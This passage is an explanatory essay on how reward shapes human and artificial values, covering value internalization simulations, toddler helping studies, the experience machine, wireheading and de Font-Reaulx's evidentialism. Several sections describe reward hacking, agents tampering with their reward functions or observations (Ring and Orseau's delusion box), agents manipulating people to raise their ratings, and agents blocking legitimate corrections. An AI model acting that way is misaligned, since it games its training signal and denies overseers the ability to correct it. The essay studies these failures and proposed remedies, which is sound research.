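In a comment, Byrnes disagreed that reward becomes inactive when basic needs are met. He argued that a person who isn't hungry or cold still cares about status, and he put impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Another commenter argued that evolution had to give people drives towards mates and status as well as food, so the old drives are still active in a comfortable life.

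Millidge agreed that status is innately rewarding, but replied that people win it by living up to the values of those around them, so the same drive leads to very different behaviour in groups with different values. He added that such drives also influence which values spread through a culture. Byrnes accepted that status doesn't explain everything directly. He thinks social drives and his own circumstances taught him to act with integrity, but he now feels some pull to do so even when he is certain that nobody would catch him if he didn't.

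This narrows the disagreement considerably. Both think that an innate drive can lead someone to learn a value, which can then motivate them by itself. They still differ over how much of adult life the drives explain. Millidge told another commenter that innate rewards significantly shape adult values and that he had stressed the social side because he thought people underrated it.

Byrnes also saw no reason to give words a special role in human values. Some words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people struggle to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which mostly correspond to language. This answers the objection but weakens the claim, since few people would deny that justice is an abstract concept, and Byrnes's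 own theory relies on such concepts. Language may still matter as the main way of passing them on.

Other commenters doubted that people learn the world model without any innate guidance. Babies look at faces long before they have a practical use for them, which may help them learn about people later. Millidge answered that innate attention speeds up this learning but a pure predictor would discover faces anyway. One reader pointed out that people readily infer rules and punish those who break them, even when they gain nothing by it. Millidge thought that innate circuits might draw attention to rules and rule-breaking, but that people learn the specific rules from others.

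### An agent whose caregiver leaves

Neither account explains in detail how a value lasts after approval stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes a mechanism and tests it in simulations. An agent learns how to behave from a caregiver's social rewards while training a second network, the internal social reward model, to predict those rewards. When the caregiver leaves, the predictions replace the rewards, and the agent keeps learning from them.

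By comparison, agents without such a model stop getting social reward once the caregiver is gone and unlearn what they were taught, while agents with the model keep doing it. The update rule from the first section shows why. Suppose tidying has a stored value of 1 because the caregiver always rewarded it with 1. Without the caregiver, the reward is 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value falls to 0.35 after ten rounds of tidying and 0.04 after thirty. If the agent predicts that the caregiver would have given 1 and uses this prediction as its reward, the prediction error is zero and the value stays at 1.

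An agent could also keep its good habits by not learning anything more, but then it couldn't adapt to new situations. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, the internal model also let agents generalize to situations unlike those they had trained in. Suppose an agent has learned to put away a single block. Its habit may be useless when five blocks are in the way, but a prediction that the caregiver would approve of each block in its place can still guide the agent while it works out what to do.

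The method can fail when the agent has internalized only part of what the caregiver approves of. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its reward signal without doing what its designers intended.

An agent with an incomplete internal model might get stuck in a loop. Suppose the model has learned that putting a block in a box earns approval, but not that a real caregiver would stop approving if the agent kept taking it out again. With a discount factor of 0.9, putting the block away once is worth 1, while putting it away every second step and taking it out in between is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. While the caregiver is present, a disappointed look would correct the mistake. Once the caregiver is gone, the agent can check only against its own predictions. People may do something similar when they keep pleasing an imagined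 parent in ways the real one would find absurd.

In another simulation, with multiple agents, the learner internalized helping. Social reward taught it to help, and its internal model maintained the behavior.

Dreamer also learns to predict reward and trains on its predictions, but real reward from the game keeps correcting them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents lose this correction when the caregiver leaves, so their predictions become part of the reward function. Byrnes argued that a value can't last long if no reward follows it. A value based on this kind of internal model is an exception in principle, because the model itself provides the reward.

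The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but they don't show that children have it. They also assume that approval is rewarding. If approval is an innate reward, as Byrnes proposes, the model fits into his theory as an account of what that reward leads to. If children first have to learn to value approval, they must learn it through some other reward.

### Toddlers who help

The accounts make different predictions about children's helping, which is a good test because it starts early. If children internalize values from praise, those who get more of it should help more, keep helping when nobody is watching, and help with new chores. If they mainly learn values as concepts from their culture, the way people around them talk about kindness should affect how much they help, even if nobody praises them for being kind. Helping that begins before a child understands such talk would need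 another explanation. If helping is innately rewarding, or follows from innate sympathy, it should appear without praise.

In experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 18-month-olds watched an adult drop something out of reach or struggle with an obstacle. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, most of them helped with at least one task, without praise or any other reward, and some 14-month-olds also help spontaneously. The review *Why help others?* describes a later experiment in which 18- and 30-month-olds gave up treasured things from home, such as a blanket for an experimenter who was cold.

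These results count against the idea that children help only when they expect praise on that occasion. They are weaker evidence about where helping comes from, because an 18-month-old has already spent a long time with adults who smile when she hands them things. In *Happily Unhelpful*, parents named praise, fun and being with others as the main reasons their children helped. They reported praise even for the youngest, and one mother praised her 23-month-old son for help that usually made the job harder. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reports that encouragement and praise early in the second year are associated with more helping, both then and later. A child who has internalized this praise would help in the laboratory without being praised, just as the simulated agents did after the caregiver left. However, parents may also praise more because their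 children help more.

Rewards sometimes make children less helpful, which is harder for the internalization model to explain. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* recounts that 20-month-olds helped less after adults had rewarded them for helping, and that three-year-olds shared less after rewards for sharing. In a simple learner, an extra reward might raise the value of helping for a while, but the value should then return to its earlier level, not fall below it. The usual explanation is that the children come to think they helped for the reward, and lose interest when there isn't one. If so, the self-model is involved, because the children are drawing conclusions about their own motives, though 20-month-olds may be too young to do that.

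The timing of the reward may matter. In another study, more four- and five-year-olds helped when adults promised them a reward beforehand. The type of reward may also matter. *Why help others?* describes an experiment with 20-month-olds in which praise encouraged helping and material rewards reduced it. If that result is reliable, it fits the internalization model, which concerns social reward. But *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* concludes from Warneken and Tomasello's work that helping doesn't depend on social reinforcement, so the evidence on praise is unsettled.

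None of the studies described here separated the effects of praise and talk, but an experiment could vary them independently. Some parents would praise their children for an unfamiliar kind of helping without naming it, while others would discuss it warmly in stories but never praise their children for it. After some months, researchers could see which children helped in this way when they thought they were alone.

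### Parents, twins and peers

Children often grow up to resemble their parents, but this doesn't by itself show that caregivers pass on values, because children also share their parents' genes. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* points out that much of what looks like the effect of upbringing may be genetic. Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people.

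*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that growing up in the same family usually has only a modest effect on adult traits. Some values may be an exception. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* examined two political attitudes in twins and their families: right-wing authoritarianism, roughly a belief in obedience and convention, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through the environment as well as through genes, but their environmental influence on social dominance orientation was negligible. For authoritarianism in particular, surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings mattered more with age. Those surroundings could include friends and classmates, which would fit Haidt's suggestion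 about peers.

A small effect of family is a problem for accounts that rely on parents, but much less of a problem for Millidge's. Twin studies explain differences between people in the sample. If everyone in a country learns from the same books, schools and gossip that slavery is wrong, a twin study will have little variation to explain. Children who move between countries would provide a better test. If Haidt is right about the ages from 9 to 15, a child who moves at eight should end up with the moral feelings of the new country, and one who moves at sixteen should keep more of the old ones, even if both have the same parents.

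## The experience machine, heroin and agents that control their own reward

Someone who moves to another country may know in advance that living there will change what they enjoy. The calculations so far have mostly ignored this kind of change. When the cook planned her dinner, she predicted her friend's health and her own hunger, but she assumed the rule turning states into reward would stay the same. A person whose world model includes their own reward system can also imagine plans that would alter it, and "expected future reward" then becomes ambiguous.

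### Two ways to score a future

The cook could predict the reward signal she would receive later, whatever produces it by then. Or she could predict what the world would be like and apply the reward function she has today. If rₜ is the reward function she will have t steps from now, and r₀ is the one she has now, the two readings are

Predicted signal: V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ(sₜ) ]

Present function: V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r₀(sₜ) ]

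A person can score a possible future by the reward signal she predicts she would receive, or by applying her present reward function to what she predicts would happen. Both methods give an ordinary dinner the same score, because the dinner doesn't change her reward function. But suppose a machine would send her brain a reward signal worth 100 over the rest of her life, while an ordinary life would bring 10, all of it from friendships. If she uses the predicted signal, she scores the machine 100 and the ordinary life 10. If she uses her present function, she scores the machine 0, because that future contains no friendships, and the ordinary life 10.

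That 0 depends on what her reward function takes as its input. If it responds only to experiences, such as a familiar face or a kind word, a good enough simulation could supply those, and her present function, unchanged, would rate the simulation highly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it. The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters.

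| | Predicted signal | Present function, applied to predicted experiences | Present function, applied to the predicted world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life with friends | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A wire that delivers the signal directly | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A simulation of wonderful friends | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A pill that lifts her mood but leaves her friendships alone | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The last row assumes that her present function gives no weight to mood for its own sake.

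Judging outcomes by the present reward function also requires deciding which changes count as new circumstances and which count as a new reward function. The equations don't settle this. If hunger is part of the cook's state, her present function can rate tonight's dinner highly even though she is full now. But if being drugged is also part of her state, her present function might rate heroin highly in that state. Most people don't mind getting hungry again but would mind becoming addicted, and a theory has to explain why they treat the two changes differently.

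### Nozick's machine

The best-known case of this kind is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. It could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really "floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to your brain". In a 1989 version, you choose your experiences for the rest of your life and forget that you have entered the machine. Friendly aliens offer everyone a machine, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people.

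Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Philosophers have often treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. It also bears on motivation, because someone who chose by predicted reward signal, or by predicted experience, should accept. A refusal suggests that people judge the world they expect to live in as well as the experiences they expect to have.

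People who refuse to plug in could still be seeking pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes Matthew Silverstein's argument that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to conflict with it. People may also refuse partly because the thought of plugging in upsets them. Neither point gives much support to the predicted-signal reading. Reward may have taught someone to love her friends, but her desire can now be about the friends rather than the reward. Anyone who chose by adding up future signals would accept a few minutes of distress about plugging in for a lifetime of bliss.

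### Would people plug in?

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 84% refused to plug in. Some of their reasons were not the ones Nozick had in mind. About a third of those who refused raised worries that the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down, and some said they had responsibilities to other people.

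Felipe De Brigard suspected that people prefer the life they are used to. His 2010 study asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the story, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Each version went to 24 students. When reality meant a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred the machine. When it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. When De Brigard said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed. Basil Smith later asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question, and 71% stayed.

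Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, would explain why people refuse to enter the machine and then refuse to leave it. Some accounts compare the 84% who turned down Nozick's machine with the 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's study, but the 13% comes from the prison version, and people would avoid prison even without a bias. The Monaco version is a fairer test, though even there some students may have stayed because they had good reason not to lose everyone they knew. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) keeps status quo bias as an explanation, adds aversion to risk, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

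Reversing the story also reverses the bias, so Weijers tried to balance it instead. He described a stranger called Boris who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and half in reality. Of 82 people who considered what would be best for Boris himself, 55% chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's version. In his workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 12 points of the increase to balancing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing distracting details. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, but on these figures status quo bias explains at most part of the resistance to Nozick's machine.

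People also answer inconsistently. Guido Löhr reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. He found that professional philosophers were only slightly more consistent than non-philosophers.

The 55% who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may value reality but value that much extra pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people online about a version of the story in which both lives would be equally happy. All but eight chose the real life, and seven of those eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A critic in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies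 that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. That is a reasonable defence, but when both lives are equally happy, someone who cared very slightly about reality would give the same answer as someone who cared about nothing else.

### Friends, pills and forged notes

Other surveys better show what people would miss in the machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared it with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. Only 29% chose the machine, but 53% chose the pill. Some philosophers think the two cases are too different to compare, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. That difference is useful here because a person who takes the pill still has her real friends, so her present function would not rate it lower. But a pill is also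 more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the gap between the two results.

In 2018 Weijers tested the importance of relationships more directly. He asked 140 Americans online whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had gone into machines of their own and would never be in touch again, and 68% of them said yes. Someone who went only by the predicted signal should have accepted in both cases. Some people seem to stay in reality for particular people, and to care less about it once those people have left. In the first group, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, but Weijers tested many such traits without correcting for the number of tests.

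Smith objected that no survey can put people in the position of someone who really has to decide. Economists have attached a small real decision to the same question. In a design on the AEA RCT Registry (2023), participants choose for another participant, Alex, who wants two economics books with handwritten notes from their authors. Alex could instead get the same books with forged notes, and he would never be able to tell. The researchers ask how much of a surprise bonus Alex should lose to get the genuine notes, even if nobody tells him which he has. This appears to be the plan for Arrieta Zefferino's study *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, which found that 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believed, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both.

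These answers count against the idea that people care only about experiences. But most of the questions are about what is good for someone, and a person can think that the real notes are better for Alex without much wanting real notes herself.

### Heroin

A reader of *Human preferences as RL critic values* used heroin, which unlike the experience machine is real, to challenge Herd's suggestion that a person's values are roughly what the critic estimates. The reader argued that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but that it would be wrong to say they prefer it. Separated from the rest of the brain, their reward circuits would assign heroin a very high value and contain no sign that they don't want it. The reader thought that this information lies in learned behaviour, which reward has shaped over a lifetime and which now conflicts with how the reward system would respond to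 the drug.

Herd replied that the critic still determines the choice when people refuse heroin, because they also think about what would follow. He strongly prefers not to spend his life stealing to pay for another fix. If someone doesn't think about the consequences, the decision depends on the critic's estimate that heroin will be wonderful. If withdrawal and decline come to mind, the critic evaluates those too, and the choice depends on a rough sum of its estimates.

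Suppose the drug brings a reward of 100 today and −20 on every day after that, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. Its value is

100 − 20 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 100 − 180 = −80

An agent that chooses by the predicted signal can therefore refuse heroin. But suppose a drug is free, harms nobody and produces a signal of 100 every day forever. Its value is 100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1,000, so by Herd's sum the agent should take it. Anyone who would still refuse is either relying on an old distrust of drugs or judging the future by what they care about now. We can't tell which from ordinary heroin, because on both readings the agent should refuse it.

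Herd thinks a critic can learn not to assign a high value to daydreams, since someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be very hungry by evening. This defence works less well for drugs, because a drug produces the signal that the critic learns from.

### A wire in the brain

In Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, rats produced the signal even more directly, by pressing a lever that sent electric current to their brains. Researchers call this wireheading. Hibbard (2015) writes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that the rats preferred the lever to food, and Everitt and colleagues add that they neglected sleep too. Electrodes have had similar effects on some patients. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain and came to stimulate herself for much of the day, neglecting her family.

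Such cases show how strongly the signal can train behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about how animals evaluate imagined futures. When a rat happens to press the lever, it gets a burst of current, and the ordinary update rule raises the stored value of pressing. An agent with no world model would also learn to press. To show that a rat chooses the wire because it predicts the signal, an experimenter would need a rat that sought out the wire before ever feeling the current, much as the salt-deprived rats went to the lever before they had ever found salt pleasant.

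Addiction is hard to interpret for the same reason. After many doses, the drug and everything associated with it have high stored values, so a user may go back to it without comparing possible futures. Yet many users try to stop, and some give their money to a relative so they can't spend it on drugs. A woman who does this predicts that she will want the drug on Friday night and acts now to stop herself from buying it. She seems to be judging Friday by what she cares about today, though Herd could say she is adding up the misery that would follow. Some cravings may fit neither explanation, if Berridge and Robinson are right that drugs can increase "wanting" without increasing the pleasure a person expects.

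Judging the drug by her present function also protects her only as long as she keeps that function. If she tries the drug once at a party, the reward trains her critic, and the next week she may judge the drug by different standards.

### The delusion box

Idealised artificial agents make the problem easier to study, because researchers can specify exactly what each agent maximises. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents closely related to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its own observations to anything it likes. They also assumed that the agent's program is part of its environment, which can read and rewrite it.

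They compared four kinds of agent. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to show itself the highest possible reward. After that, only damage to its program could lower its score, so under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. An agent with some other goal can use the box to make it look as if it has reached that goal, and one that tries to predict its observations can make them very predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge behaves entirely as expected. It has no use for the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

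In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box a precise analogy to the wire in the rat's brain, at least for agents that maximise reward. But the rats learned about the wire by using it, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents can work out what the box would do. The result therefore depends on the agents' great foresight, as well as on defining success by what an agent observes. It doesn't show that an animal, or a program like Dreamer, would discover such a box.

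### Changing the judge

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should calculate utility, its measure of how good things are, from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. If the model contains a friend and a box that produces pictures of friends, entering the box doesn't add a friend to the model. Hibbard's proposal corresponds to the last column of the table. It requires the agent to have an accurate model and its designers to have a way to identify friends in that model. Identifying them is the difficulty Byrnes raises about innate circuits and learned concepts. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard showed only that the method works in specific cases.

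His 2015 paper applies a similar idea to an agent that learns to predict its own future values along with everything else. This self-model lets it foresee, for example, that more computing power would help it do better later. To evaluate a future, the agent simulates people who picture that future and rate it. But the agent might get higher ratings by making the people easier to please.

Hibbard therefore has the agent compare how people would rate the same events before and after its action. If people would rate the events 6 beforehand and 9 afterwards, the extra 3 points come from changes in the people, so the action scores 0. If they would instead rate the events 5 afterwards, the action keeps its original score of 6. Hibbard offers no proof that this will prevent manipulation. The agent learns from past actions which ones score 0, and it may fail to recognise a new kind of manipulation.

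A person who applied this rule to herself would have to refuse heroin, which makes its user easier to please. But she would also have to refuse a course on opera, because afterwards she would rate the same performance higher. People often want to acquire new tastes. If they judge the future by their present function, something about having the taste must already appeal to them, such as the thought of being an opera lover or of evenings with a friend who is one.

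### Keeping the present function

Everitt and colleagues study agents that can alter their own reward function. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and three rocks, and can also rewrite its reward function so that rocks count as diamonds. Pushing the diamond into the goal area earns a reward of 1. Rewriting the function and pushing in the three rocks earns a reward of 3, but under the original function that outcome is worth −3.

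*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a solution that several researchers had already proposed. The agent uses its world model to simulate where each plan would lead, and scores the results with its current reward function. It then has no reason to rewrite that function to raise its score.

Everitt and colleagues support this with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. By their definition, an agent has a reason to bring something about as a means to reward if it can do so and doing so increases its reward. In the standard design, arrows run from the agent's action to its later reward function, and from there to its later rewards, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with that function. When the agent scores everything with its current reward function, the second arrow disappears, so the agent no longer has that reason. Such a diagram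 can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

The proof assumes that the diagram includes every relevant influence, that the world moves in steps, and that each state depends only on the previous state and action. It covers what an agent has reason to do, but not whether training would produce such an agent. Fixing the function also doesn't protect its inputs. A rule that counts diamonds through a camera would still give a high score to a photograph of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore need a separate solution to that problem, and they show that the two solutions can be combined.

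Scoring the future by the current reward function can create a different incentive, which is to keep that function from changing. The agent has this incentive if it expects a later version of itself to act on a new function, unless its designers make it ignore what later versions will do. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing legitimate updates as tampering. For example, an agent that is still learning whether its users want rocks or diamonds might block a correction that would have let it learn which they want.

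If Byrnes's theory is right, people work much like agents with the current-function design, because their innate circuits respond to the thought of a plan while they are having it. Someone who pictures the tank, knowing that her friends will not be in it, may find the thought unpleasant even if she would enjoy the machine. But these circuits receive only rough predictions about the body and other people's feelings. If she pictures the simulated friends vividly enough and briefly forgets that they aren't real, the same circuits may make the machine attractive to her.

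## Is reward the thing valued, or evidence of it?

If Byrnes is right, circuits in a woman's hypothalamus produce the reward that taught her to love her friends, yet she does not seem to be trying to make those circuits respond. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a conference talk, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this kind of problem the puzzle of reward. In reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal that corrects the agent's stored values and the quantity the agent tries to maximize. In a person, a signal that corrects stored values has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce. But a person may ultimately aim at the truth or at her children's happiness, things no innate circuit could easily detect.

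Many things matter to people only because of what they lead to, so it helps to set those aside first. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, splits the value of an outcome into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how good the outcome o is for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much it changes the expected value of a later outcome xᵢ. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 40% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 4 to 1, so the impact is 3. If the injection itself is worth −1, being vaccinated has a total value of 2. Someone who only watched her choose might conclude that she finds injections rewarding.

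Flu is presumably bad because it causes fever and aches, so the same formula applies to it. The chain has to end in something with its own r, but it is unclear what r stands for in people.

### Innate signals

According to nativism, reward consists of the signals that innate circuits produce in response to things like rich food, sex and injury. Everything else, such as a $20 note, is valuable because it helps us get or avoid those things. Nativism fits the theory of learning well, because the update rule needs a number to compare with the agent's expectations, and a circuit for sweetness can supply one from birth.

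De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism turns love and science into ways of setting off innate circuits. On that view, a mathematician who spends twenty years on a proof would be after the signals that success might bring. And if the signal is the goal, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. But people see similar behaviour, such as scrolling on a phone for hours, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they reflect on it.

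A longer list of innate rewards makes the first objection less severe. If a friend's happiness is innately rewarding, as Byrnes proposes, then kindness is not a means of getting food, but it would still be a means of getting a signal. A nativist could reply that innate signals only train desires, which are for other things. A man may have started watching birds because his father praised him for it, and now simply want to see birds. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that he wants the signal, so the nativist no longer has an account of what r stands for.

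### Acquired goals

The goal-based view instead ties reward to what people want for its own sake, including goals they have learned. Juechems and Summerfield point out that people work hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is having done it, and even finish tasks they know will leave them worse off. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that we learn set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and physical health, and that getting closer to one of them is rewarding in the way that becoming less hungry is. In their model, people try to keep all these goals in balance, and attend most to whichever is furthest from its set point. This would explain why someone who has plenty of savings but has neglected their friends might find an evening with them more rewarding than another day's pay.

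This view fits the way people ordinarily explain what they do. A mathematician trying to prove the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, would say she wants the proof. Research on learning also supports the idea that goals can change what counts as a reward. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews findings that a person's goal affects how they represent situations, actions and outcomes. For example, losing at chess may be a success for a father who wants his daughter to enjoy the game. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, the same researchers describe people as using personal goals to "hack" the definition of reward.

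De Font-Reaulx objects that a proof and a mouthful of sugar play very different roles in the mind, so it would be strange if both were reward in the same sense. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) offers a partial answer. It suggests that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which takes effort, and replace it with a simplified rule after consistent experience. A new baker might compare each loaf with a list of instructions, but after a year just tap the bottom and listen for a hollow sound, which is almost as simple as tasting something. But nobody has had consistent experience of proving the Goldbach conjecture, so the mathematician can't have formed a rule in this way.

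His more serious objection is that if people learn their ultimate goals, something must determine which goals are worth learning, which is what an ultimate goal was supposed to do. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that theories of learning often take goals as given. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues suggest that people choose goals partly by how much progress they can make. If progress is rewarding from birth, the regress ends in an innate reward, as nativism claims. Progress also can't be the whole answer, since someone may improve as quickly at cheating as at chess.

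### Evidence of something hidden

Both views assume that the teaching signal is also the ultimate aim. De Font-Reaulx's own view, evidentialism, separates the two. He proposes that the mind represents a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and tries to get as much of it as possible. Reward signals, which are innate and simple, are evidence of how much basic value something has.

He compares this to seeing how far away a cup is. Light on the retina changes the brain's estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the cup, not the light. In the abstract of his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he argues more generally that a rational agent doesn't determine an option's value any more than it determines its weight, and can only estimate both.

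Someone might object that evidentialism also turns love into a means, in this case a means to basic value. An evidentialist could reply that basic value is like weight. A stone's weight isn't a separate thing one gets by picking up the stone, and a friendship's basic value would likewise be how good the friendship is.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value u of each state. The agent never observes θ. It has beliefs about it, which it updates after each reward signal, and it values a plan by averaging over those beliefs as well as over possible futures:

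V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ u_θ(sₜ) ]

Suppose that a woman has joined a choir and doesn't know whether singing is good or not, so she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If singing is good, a rehearsal produces a strong reward signal with probability 0.8, and if it isn't, with probability 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) She loves her first rehearsal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that singing is good becomes

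(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If singing is worth 10 when it is good and 0 otherwise, her estimate of its value rises from 5 to 8. A second strong signal would raise the probability that singing is good to about 0.94.

Suppose she now finds out that somebody put a drug in her tea before the first rehearsal, and that the drug produces a strong signal whatever she is doing. The signal was then certain whether or not singing is good, so it isn't evidence about singing, and her probability stays at 0.5. If she thinks there is an even chance that somebody drugged her, the signal had a probability of 0.9 if singing is good and 0.6 if it isn't, and her probability that singing is good becomes 0.6. David Lorell, who has developed a similar view with John Wentworth, compares this reasoning to working out why the grass is wet. Wet grass is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once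 you know that the sprinkler was on.

A rational agent of this kind has no reason to wirehead, because it would only be giving itself false evidence. Suppose the choir singer could take a pill that produced the signal and made her forget taking it. Afterwards she would believe that singing was probably good, but singing would be no better than before. She knows this when she decides, so the pill does not appeal to her.

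This view is close to judging the future by one's present reward function, but it leaves more room for learning. Under Hibbard's rule, a course on opera is as suspect as heroin, since both would make a person easier to please. An evidentialist can say that the course helps the person find out how good opera was all along, while heroin corrupts the evidence. This distinction is attractive, but both change the signals the person receives, and an evidentialist still needs a way to tell which change made the signals more accurate.

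De Font-Reaulx also shows that an agent doesn't have to calculate with probabilities to learn in this way. If the reward signal is right on average, temporal-difference learning settles on the correct values, at least when the agent stores a separate value for each state. Evidentialism is therefore compatible with the findings on dopamine. But those findings can't favour it over nativism, because the same update rule produces the same prediction errors whether the signal is the goal or evidence of it.

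### When the signal misleads

The proof fails if the signal is wrong on average, because more experience can then make the agent more confident in a false belief. De Font-Reaulx describes an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose cake is not good but produces a strong signal 80% of the time, and the agent assumes that only good things produce strong signals this often. Each strong signal multiplies the agent's odds that cake is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each weak one divides them by 4. After ten slices, eight with a strong signal and two with a weak one, the odds that cake is good are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

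The agent might correct itself by other means. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without tasting anything. This works only if the person already values health or something it leads to, and they must have been born with that value or learned it from other signals. Stomach ache and shortness of breath, for example, can correct a fondness for cake. But if all the signals mislead in the same direction, as they might for a cult member whose friends, meals and sense of purpose all depend on staying, no signal is left to correct the others.

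The comparison with seeing is weaker here. A person who misjudges the distance to a cup can find the error by reaching for it, because touch doesn't depend on the light at her retina. It is unclear what the equivalent check would be for value.

The agent also needs to start with some idea of how signals relate to basic value, such as the 0.8 and 0.2 for singing. It can't learn those numbers by comparing signals with basic value, because it never observes basic value. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret these signals so that they steer us towards what is good for us. This may be right, but evidentialism then has to explain where the first assumptions about evidence come from, just as the goal-based view has to explain where the first goals come from.

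### More than a label

If nobody can observe basic value, we might wonder whether the term refers to anything. De Font-Reaulx replies that he defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to regulate how motivated a person is. He imagines Kurt, who tries to make his life as holy as possible. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats the question of whether anything makes such estimates accurate as a separate one.

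This shows that Kurt's idea of holiness is more than a label, because it explains what he does, but not that his reward signals are evidence of anything. If nothing is holy, a signal can change Kurt's estimate but can't make it more accurate. One possible answer is that the hidden quantity is whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But then a couple who adopt a child and love her as much as they could love any child might be mistaken about value, which few people would accept.

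Evidentialism predicts that people will discount a good or bad feeling when they learn where it came from. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on sunny days, unless the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Those interviewed seemed to treat a low mood as evidence about their lives until they noticed another explanation. But much larger surveys have since found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction, so this result is weak support for evidentialism at best.

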